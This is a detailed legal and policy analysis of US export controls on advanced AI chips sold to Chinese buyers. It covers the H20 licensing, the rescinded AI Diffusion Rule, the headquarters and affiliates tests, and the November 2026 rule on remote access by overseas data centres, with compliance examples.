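On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter, as the government had done in August 2022, that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The letter also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published test did not measure these, and 3A090 remained unchanged. AMD announced on 15 April that it had received the same kind of requirement for its MI308, which Global Trade Alert's *Government imposes export license requirement on AMD’s MI308 chips to China* records as a measure against a single firm.

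Nvidia had built and ordered H20s for the Chinese market, which closed without notice, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). In the same quarter, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The next quarter, its sales to customers with a Chinese billing address were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier (Fortune, 2025).

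In August 2025 the government began to grant licences for the H20. It did this through decisions on individual applications, without withdrawing the letter or publishing a new review policy. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but according to Nvidia's filing they never published a regulation to that effect.

The revenue-sharing arrangement was legally awkward because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Defenders can argue that a company may volunteer a share of its revenue. Critics can reply that a payment is hardly voluntary when the company needs the licence to make the sale and must pay to get it. They can also object that sharing the proceeds does not make a chip less dangerous to national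 security, and that the case for requiring a licence is weak if the chip poses no danger. A defender could answer that the H20 was a borderline case, and that the administration thought some sales worthwhile because they kept Chinese developers using American technology.

Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under those licences, so a 15 percent share would have come to $9 million. Sales were low partly because of the Chinese government. After members of Congress proposed compulsory tracking features for chips, it publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in security weaknesses and discouraged companies from buying American data-centre chips. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that US rules allowed.

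The relaxation for the H200 in January 2026 again changed only the review policy. The government also took its share in a more conventional legal form, a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia has to pay it because the licences require the chips to enter the United States for inspection on their way to China.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. In a press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS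 promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Both took 18 months, and in the meantime the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US rules.

Direct sales of advanced chips to China have required a licence since 2022, but it became unclear whether sales to Chinese companies abroad still did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains why. In November 2023, BIS put the requirement for these companies in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on end uses and end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the stronger ".a" chips to § 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the part for Chinese companies had lapsed too. A literal reading gave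 the perverse result that a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia would clearly have needed a licence for the weaker ".b" chips, whose requirement had not moved, but perhaps not for ".a" chips such as the H200. BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026, saying that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

A second doubt was whether Commerce should have reported its decision not to enforce to Congress and GAO. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress has a chance to reject it. Commerce had sent them nothing about its press release. GAO considered the question in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision of 12 May 2026.

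GAO treated the planned rescission in the press release as a first step that was not yet open to review, because Commerce had not begun the formal process. It concluded that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to every company under the AI Diffusion Rule, governed future conduct and put a policy into effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only announcing how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that such an announcement is not a final action under the test a federal appeals court applied in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). GAO replied that the *Soundboard* test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review the agency's actions. GAO also found that the exception for internal procedure did not apply, because the instruction relieved outside companies of licensing and reporting duties. It had reached a similar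 conclusion in January 2026 about a regulator that used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement for credit unions.

Lawyers disagreed about how much GAO's finding mattered. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action excused companies from complying. Baker McKenzie called the finding a "procedural irregularity". Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected it to have little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but thought it had added to the confusion.

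These views are compatible because an export can legally require a licence even when officials have been told not to penalise exporters who lack one. Before the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter would not have needed a licence to send H200s to a Brazilian company. On GAO's reasoning, an exporter that did so in the summer of 2025 did need one, although the officials who could have punished it had orders not to. The government generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so an exporter without a licence was relying on every administration in that period to keep to the same policy. It would have a strong defence, having followed a public statement by the agency in charge.

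On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restored the earlier list of countries with five additions. BIS said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The November rule also widened the licence requirement again, with the control on overseas data centres. Its text rarely uses "AI" because a presidential order now has agencies write "Super Intelligence", or "SI".

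### Whether the requirement has steadily tightened

Accounts of the controls often describe them as growing steadily tighter. The table sets out the main steps and what each one changed.

| Date | Measure | What moved | What it caught | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | Requirement, for two companies | A100, H100, MI250 and Nvidia chips matching the A100 | Other makers; chips with slower links |
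| October 2022 | First chip rule | Requirement and review policy | Any maker's chip with a performance of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s, to China | A800 and H800; most sales to Chinese companies abroad |
| October 2023 | TPP and density test | Requirement; separate review policies by country | A800, H800, L4, RTX 4090; Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide | H20; memory sold separately; rented computing |
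| December 2024 | Memory rule | Requirement | High-bandwidth memory sold on its own | Memory inside processors such as the H20 |
| January 2025 | Chip-factory rule | Requirement, through a presumption | Advanced logic chips of unproven performance | Chips that qualified for one of the ways to rebut it |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Requirement, worldwide | The strongest data-centre chips to any country; model weights | BIS never enforced it |
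| April 2025 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD | Requirement, for two companies | H20, MI308 and Nvidia chips with the H20's memory or link speed | Chips with slower memory and links |
| August 2025 | H20 licences | Neither; BIS approved applications | Nothing new | H20 still needed a licence |
| January 2026 | H200 policy | Review policy | Nothing new | H200 still needed a licence |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Requirement | Chips for data centres serving Chinese companies; five more countries | Chinese customers using under 12 million TPP at a data centre |

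Each change to the licence requirement itself has widened it for sales to China, and no published change since 2022 has removed a GPU from the list. The changes came at uneven intervals. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. Nearly 14 months passed before the memory rule, three more changes followed within about four months, and the requirement for China then did not widen again for 19 months.

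The largest extension on paper was the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned before anyone had to comply. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. After a trade truce with Beijing, it suspended that change in November until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension mattered more for processors below the 3A090 limits, because a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could still buy them as an ordinary customer. Chips in 3A090 were less affected, since the headquarters test already covered most Chinese-owned affiliates.

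While the licence requirement has expanded, BIS has become more willing to grant licences. In 2022 it reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In 2025 it approved individual licences for the H20, and in 2026 it published a policy of case-by-case review for a chip more than six times as powerful. Nvidia tells its investors that the controls are "shifting and expanding", and although it has a commercial interest in complaining, both words are accurate. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS has expanded the controls "in fits and starts", which is right for the requirement but leaves out the change in how readily BIS will grant a licence.

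The licence requirement also became tighter without any new rule, because the 4,800 threshold in 3A090 has stayed the same since October 2022 while chips have improved. At that time, the best GPU that Nvidia had on general sale was the A100, at 4,992. A B200 is rated at 36,000, so a buyer limited to chips just under 4,800 now gets about 13 percent as much computing power per chip as American customers can buy, down from nearly the same amount in 2022. The 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review is about 58 percent of a B200. If BIS leaves that ceiling unchanged too, the January 2026 relaxation will allow a smaller share of the best chip's computing power with each new generation.

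## Working out whether a buyer counts as Chinese

Once an exporter knows that a chip or server is an advanced computing item, it has to identify the buyer and the buyer's owners, because a sale to Kuala Lumpur or Frankfurt can need the same licence as a sale to Shanghai.

### How the headquarters test works

Under § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips or computers "for an entity" if that entity or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. China is one of the 22 countries in the group. The test came into force on 17 November 2023.

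The exporter has to trace the buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent company and find out where that parent is headquartered. CM Trade Law (2026) advises exporters to identify the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever they operate. A company's place of registration can be misleading. Alibaba, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, so it and its foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese under the test.

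The test applies only outside the United States. A Beijing company's subsidiary in California can buy an H200 server for use there without an export licence, but anyone who then ships the server to the parent, or to a sister company in Vietnam, needs one.

### The guidance of May 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers wherever the goods went, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose not to enforce that rule, which left exporters unsure for a year whether the headquarters test still applied to the stronger ".a" items. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, explaining that the promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement covered only sales to buyers without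 a Chinese headquarters or parent.

Hundreds of thousands of chips may have been sold in the meantime, according to one unnamed person in the chip supply chain, cited in a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026) in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. No official count exists to check that figure against. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter about the requirement. But that letter would not have stopped an independent server maker or distributor from selling systems with Nvidia chips to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

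BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips they had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define the term. The concession does not excuse past sellers or permit new purchases. BIS also referred exporters to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) suggests that this may signal closer attention to past sales.

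### What "for an entity" means

In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS interpreted the words "for an entity" more broadly than many exporters had. As Holland & Knight quote the preamble, the control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments in which a Chinese company is the final recipient or end user. BIS says it also covers shipments on a Chinese company's behalf, such as a sale in which the Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or a shipment to a data centre where a Chinese company is the only or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

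Suppose a Malaysian company orders 100 H200s for its own data centre and has agreed to rent 60 of them to an AI developer in Hangzhou. On BIS's "for an entity" reading, the supplier needs a licence because most of the capacity is for a Chinese company. This reading has no minimum order size. The separate control on data centres starts at 12 million TPP, so it would not apply to the 60 H200s, which total about 950,000. If the Malaysian company instead orders 10,000 H200s and rents 4,000 to the developer, the Chinese share is 40 percent and the "for an entity" reading no longer applies. The supplier would still come under the separate control, because 4,000 H200s total 63 million TPP.

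Several law firms doubt that the 2023 text meant this all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the text did not expressly mention providing computing power as a service, and that BIS is now applying its reading retroactively. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. BIS's record supports these doubts. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud computing but has not passed Congress. WilmerHale take that support to mean that BIS thought it needed a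 change in the law.

The advisory opinions do not settle the question, because they concern renting out computing power, while § 744.23 concerns delivering hardware. A data centre could be free to rent to a Chinese customer even though its supplier needed a licence to ship the chips, if the supplier knew at the time who the chips were for. The objection about fair notice is harder to answer, because companies built businesses on the narrower reading for three years and BIS did not correct them. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule if that reading would unfairly surprise the affected companies.

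The part of the reading about purchasers is easier to defend. In 2020 BIS clarified that its Entity List restrictions apply when a listed company is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, according to Visual Compliance's *Clarification of Entity List Requirements for Listed Entities* (2020). Exporters were therefore used to checking who was paying as well as who was receiving. None of those four roles clearly describes a customer who rents time on someone else's machine.

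BIS wants companies to report their own violations of the requirement as the agency now interprets it. Penalty cases have a five-year limit, so shipments from November 2023 stay open to penalties until November 2028. A supplier that sold to a data centre with one large Chinese tenant has to choose between reporting a sale it believed was lawful and hoping that BIS does not find it.

### The Entity List, military end users and the Pentagon's list

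Three other sets of restrictions and lists are easy to confuse with the headquarters test. They cover different companies, and one of them does not restrict exports.

| Measure | Who it covers | Which goods | Effect on an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country | Advanced computing items | Licence needed |
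| Entity List | Parties that BIS names | Usually everything subject to the EAR | Licence needed, usually refused |
| Military end-user rules | Armed forces and those who support them, named or not | For China, a fixed set of goods that includes many ordinary electronics | Licence needed, usually refused |
| Pentagon's 1260H list | Companies the Defense Department identifies as Chinese military companies | None | None |

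The Entity List identifies companies by name, and an exporter that ships to a listed company without a licence breaks the rules even if it never checked the list. The headquarters test depends on ownership and applies only to purchases of advanced computing items, so it covers a Shanghai online retailer buying those items even if BIS has never suspected it of anything. If a buyer is both Chinese and on the Entity List, both requirements apply, and the more lenient policy for the H200 does not override the policy attached to the listing.

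Under the military end-user rules, the exporter has to consider what the buyer does. Searching BIS's Military End-User List is not enough, because the list has few entries and, as JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* notes, a company can be a military end user without appearing on it. The rules matter most for processors below the 3A090 limits, which an ordinary Chinese company can often buy without a licence.

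The Pentagon's 1260H list is named after a section of a 2021 defence law. Legally, it mainly affects the Defense Department's own purchasing, and it creates no licence requirement under the EAR. A listing can still damage a company's reputation and make American sellers nervous. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in February 2026, withdrew the list, and named all three again in June, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but BIS still approved chip sales to it in 2026.

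### The affiliates rule and its second suspension

Traditionally, a company's place on the Entity List did not affect its subsidiaries if they were legally separate and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not named them. On 29 September 2025, BIS introduced the affiliates rule, which applied the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The agency's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the earlier position as a loophole, because it excluded unnamed companies even when they had extensive corporate and financial ties to listed ones.

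National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how to calculate ownership. The exporter adds together the stakes of all the listed owners, so holdings of 30 and 20 percent by two listed companies are enough to trigger the rule. Indirect ownership counts too, because a subsidiary that reaches 50 percent passes the restriction on to any company it owns at least half of. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the restriction covers the factory even though the listed company's share of it is only 30 percent. Control without ownership does not count, so a listed party that appoints most of the board but holds 40 percent of the shares does not trigger the rule. The rule does not cover companies in the United States.

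Smaller stakes are a warning sign. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign customer must find out how much before going ahead, or apply for a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls* warns that finding this out is especially hard when the customer is privately owned. An affiliate that thinks the rule is unfair to it can ask BIS to exclude it by amending its owner's entry.

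The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products depend on. It was due to end on 9 November 2026. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that in September the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November BIS published a matching extension of the suspension.

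The affiliates rule did not return in November 2026 and is still suspended as of early December. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS left the text unchanged, and the requirements will come back after 10 January unless BIS acts again. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension and left them for a later rulemaking.

Lawyers may disagree about what exporters must do while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to investigate partial ownership continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's description of the suspension as covering the part of the EAR that contains this duty. A careful exporter would investigate anyway, because it must already follow up signs that a customer may be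 buying for somebody else.

### Four buyers

Each of the following buyers wants the same product, a server with eight Nvidia H200s, which falls under ECCN 4A090.a.

A supplier needs a licence to sell to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company because the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the application faces a presumption of denial. Since 19 November 2026, Malaysia has also been one of five countries to which these items need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the sale to BIS. BIS reviews those applications case by case, but a Chinese-owned buyer still faces the presumption of denial. The subsidiary is treated more strictly than its parent, which could have the same server sent from the United States to Beijing under the more lenient January policy on the H200.

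**A Singapore firm with a Chinese minority shareholder.** Suppose the Singaporean founder owns 70 percent and a company in Shenzhen owns 30. The firm is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent, so it does not count as Chinese under the headquarters test. Until November 2026 it could have bought the server without a licence under the rules BIS was enforcing. It now needs one because Singapore is another of the five countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a case-by-case review that considers how well the destination enforces its own export controls.

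The answer is less certain if the Shenzhen shareholder has special voting rights or chooses the directors. Holland & Knight reads a note to the new data-centre control as defining "ultimate parent" by control as well as ownership, and an exporter would be unwise to assume that BIS will read the headquarters test more narrowly. If the Shenzhen company is on the Entity List, its 30 percent stake does not extend the list's restrictions to the Singapore firm. If the affiliates rule returns in January, a second listed shareholder with 20 percent would bring the firm within that rule, although neither shareholder is its parent.

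The chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a server delivered there needs a licence even if the buyer belongs to a French retailer. If the retailer's Hong Kong office orders the server for a warehouse in Lyon instead, neither the destination nor the headquarters test requires a licence, because the warehouse and the parent company are both in France.

The result changes if the office belongs to a Shenzhen group and has the server sent to a Thai company's data centre in Bangkok. The recipient is Thai, but the purchaser is Chinese, which is BIS's first example of a sale "for an entity". The same reading covers a Thai intermediary that places the order with the Shenzhen group's money. A seller that checks only the delivery address, or only the name on the invoice, would miss the Chinese company's role.

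**An American company's plant in Shanghai** falls outside the headquarters test because its ultimate parent is in the United States, but the server still needs a licence because it is going to China. An H200 server shipped from the United States can qualify for case-by-case review. If the plant later hands the server to a Chinese joint-venture partner, that is an in-country transfer and needs its own authorisation. American ownership matters more in the five countries that BIS added in November. For example, the same manufacturer could put the server in its Penang factory without a licence, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

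The plant may not need the server in Shanghai, because its engineers could use H200s in the parent company's data centre in Texas over the network. The *National Law Review* article on the November rule concludes that the rule does not cover computing power from a facility inside the United States.

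## Data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use H200s without buying them by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. It sends its programs and data over the network and gets back a trained model, while the chips stay in Malaysia. The headquarters test covers sales to Chinese companies, and for three years many exporters thought it did not cover these rentals. Since 19 November 2026, § 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence for advanced chips and servers going to foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

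The rule applies worldwide, but the business is concentrated in South-East Asia. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

A supplier needs a licence if it knows the items will go to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. As in the headquarters test, "Chinese companies" includes companies from Russia, Iran and the other Country Group D:5 countries. The control covers 3A090 and 4A090 items, their ".z" equivalents, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

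The National Law Review converts the limit into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Server with eight H200s | 126,656 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, whatever the size of the order. An order for a single server needs a licence if it is going to a data centre that already exceeds the limit, while an order for 10,000 H200s does not need one under this section if Chinese companies will be able to use only 500 of them. The definition also does not depend on how long a rental lasts, because TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 800 H200s for a weekend therefore goes over the limit, even though one with 700 all year does not.

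WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 95 such servers need roughly one megawatt. BIS's May 2025 guidance had pointed exporters towards data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the limit as a level of computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, but that level suits running models better than training them. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would need more than two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The same chips could serve a finished model to many users every day, so the rule affects Chinese companies that sell AI services abroad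 as well as those building the largest models.

### Two linked sites

Suppose an operator rents the same Chinese company 50 eight-chip H200 servers at its data centre in Johor and another 50 at its data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site provides 6,332,800 TPP, about half the limit, but together they provide 12,665,600, which is over it.

The total applies if the sites are "linked data centers", meaning that they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough. If the operator's software can move the customer's jobs between Johor and Batam, its suppliers need a licence to send further covered equipment to either site. The operator could cut the total to 94 servers, which would bring the figure to 11.9 million. It could also run the two sites separately, but then the customer could not use them as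 one machine. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule is less clear if the 50 servers in Johor go to one Chinese company and the 50 in Batam go to an unrelated one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator has to count separate customers together. Counting them together makes little sense if the aim is to stop any one developer from assembling a powerful cluster. But the control refers to access by "companies", in the plural, so a cautious operator would do it.

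### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier to a foreign data centre may not take its customer's word about how it will use the goods, although in most sales an exporter that has seen no warning signs may do so. Under a note to § 744.24, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to produce it for BIS. The checks must show whether any customer is under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. According to the *National Law Review*, BIS included control to keep companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

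If the data centre refuses to provide this information, or cannot, BIS treats that as a warning sign and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can rebut the presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. Its file therefore needs to contain the data centre's screening procedures, what they found about customers' owners, and the number of chips each Chinese customer can use across linked sites. The chip numbers are needed because a limit expressed in TPP cannot be checked against a customer list alone. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that existing rental contracts may not give operators the right to ask for all this.

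BIS interprets the control as also covering a data centre that rents to a non-Chinese company if that company trains, helps to train or merely provides AI models ("SI" in the rule's wording) for a Chinese one. For example, a data centre in Johor could fall within the control if it rents 100 H200 servers to a Singaporean start-up that uses them to build a model and then supplies the model to a bank in Shanghai. It is uncertain how much of the start-up's capacity would count towards the 12 million.

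These checks will work best on customers who answer truthfully. Chinese AI companies are already exploring access to data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find.

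### When the use changes after delivery

BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. If a company in Penang buys 2,000 H200s to serve Malaysian hospitals and later rents 800 of them to a developer in Shenzhen, it needs a licence before the rental begins. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even an operator that played no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the rule also applies to foreign data centres run by American companies.

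According to Jones Day, a supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must tell the recipient that any company that later uses them to provide Chinese companies with more than the limit must obtain one. BIS can also write to an individual company and require a licence for particular shipments, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

Operators that were already over the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application will not be enough. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect can be delivered under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

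The consequence of missing the February deadline is vague. An operator without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. An operator that received its chips lawfully and keeps serving the same customers does not obviously export, reexport or transfer anything. The more practical threat is that BIS will cut off the operator's supply of new chips, which would hurt any cloud company that wants to grow. For operators above the limit, the deadline also seems to be the "further notice" that ends the concession BIS (2026) gave existing data centres in May.

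BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case but, according to ChinaTalk, has published no factors for doing so. This is still more lenient than its treatment of direct sales. A Chinese company that wants to install 2,000 of its own H200s in Johor faces a presumption of denial, but a Malaysian operator that buys 10,000 and rents 2,000 to the same company gets a case-by-case review. If the Chinese company rents more than half of the site's computing power, the presumption of denial applies under BIS's reading of "for an entity".

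### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems" without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which video comes next on a social media app. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A system qualifies only if it was designed, and is used, exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), a system that incorporates a generative model does not qualify.

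The exemption could cover a large part of the market. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a company needs to run recommendations on a huge scale, and it also trains language models. An H200 can do either job, and an inspector looking at the rack cannot tell which it has done, so verification would depend on the operator's job records. Chris McGuire, a commentator whom ChinaTalk quotes, warned that a broad interpretation would leave "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". BIS could cite the word "exclusively" to refuse mixed use, if it checks how the GPUs are used.

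### Five more countries, and the United Arab Emirates

The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement has no threshold and applies even when there are no Chinese customers, so a supplier needs a licence to send one H200 server to a Thai university. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries.

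BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to the National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A hospital in Jakarta may therefore wait longer for a licence, or be refused one, because of how Indonesian officials police other companies. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing under the EAR for countries that tolerate evasion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five.

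Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, provided the supplier reports each month's sales to BIS. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the destination, classification, product, TPP, quantity and date. It is due on the first business day of the following month.

The exclusion removes only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company can receive servers in Johor without a licence, but it still needs one under § 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers. Some American operators were pulling back from that business before the rule appeared. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle, which has a site in Batam, cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. If those chips were H200s, their total TPP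 was more than 130 times the new limit.

Law firms describe the position of the United Arab Emirates differently. Holland & Knight lists the country as subject to a new licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the rule names only the other five. Exports to the Emirates have needed a licence since 2023, and Morrison Foerster says the November rule restores the earlier requirements for the country groups that include them. The rule most likely kept the existing requirement in a rewritten form and added only the exception for preapproved buyers. A supplier to Abu Dhabi is safest assuming it needs a licence unless every party to the sale has approval.

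### Whether BIS has authority over remote access

BIS's old advice was that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service, often sold by one foreign company to another, and doubts that the Export Control Reform Act clearly allows this.

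BIS wrote § 744.24 to require a licence for supplying hardware for a particular use, not to forbid renting out computing power. BIS has long controlled otherwise ordinary goods in this way when they are going to missile or nuclear programmes, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Wiley, writing for Legal 500, accepts that the rule does not entirely overturn the old advice, though it greatly narrows it.

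This argument is strongest when a company ships new chips to Johor, because that is an export and the Act plainly lets BIS ask what the buyer will do with them. It is weaker when an operator rents chips it already owns to a new customer. BIS then has to argue that the use has changed, and a critic can reply that the chips are running the same calculations for a different client. The February deadline is the hardest part of the rule to defend, because it applies to operators that have changed nothing.

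The proposed Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this by adding cloud access to the Export Control Reform Act. BIS's support for the bill is weaker evidence about its existing powers than WilmerHale suggests, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have. The bill has backers in both parties, but it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A statute that regulates access rather than exports might also cover Chinese companies that rent from data centres inside the United States, which § 744.24 does not. ChinaTalk expects the government to address that gap.

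A court may not rule on the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge agency rules. A test case would more likely come from a company fighting a penalty, or from one willing to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, which is harder to prove.

### How industry and Beijing responded

Suppliers quickly went further than the rule required. Before November, Nvidia refused to sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. Within two weeks of the announcement, chip sellers were turning away cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in Haider's *Neoclouds Told To Choose*. Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to South Korean press reports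 cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). *No Red Flags* adds that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Bankers are also reconsidering finance for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. Aolani says it is working to stay compliant.

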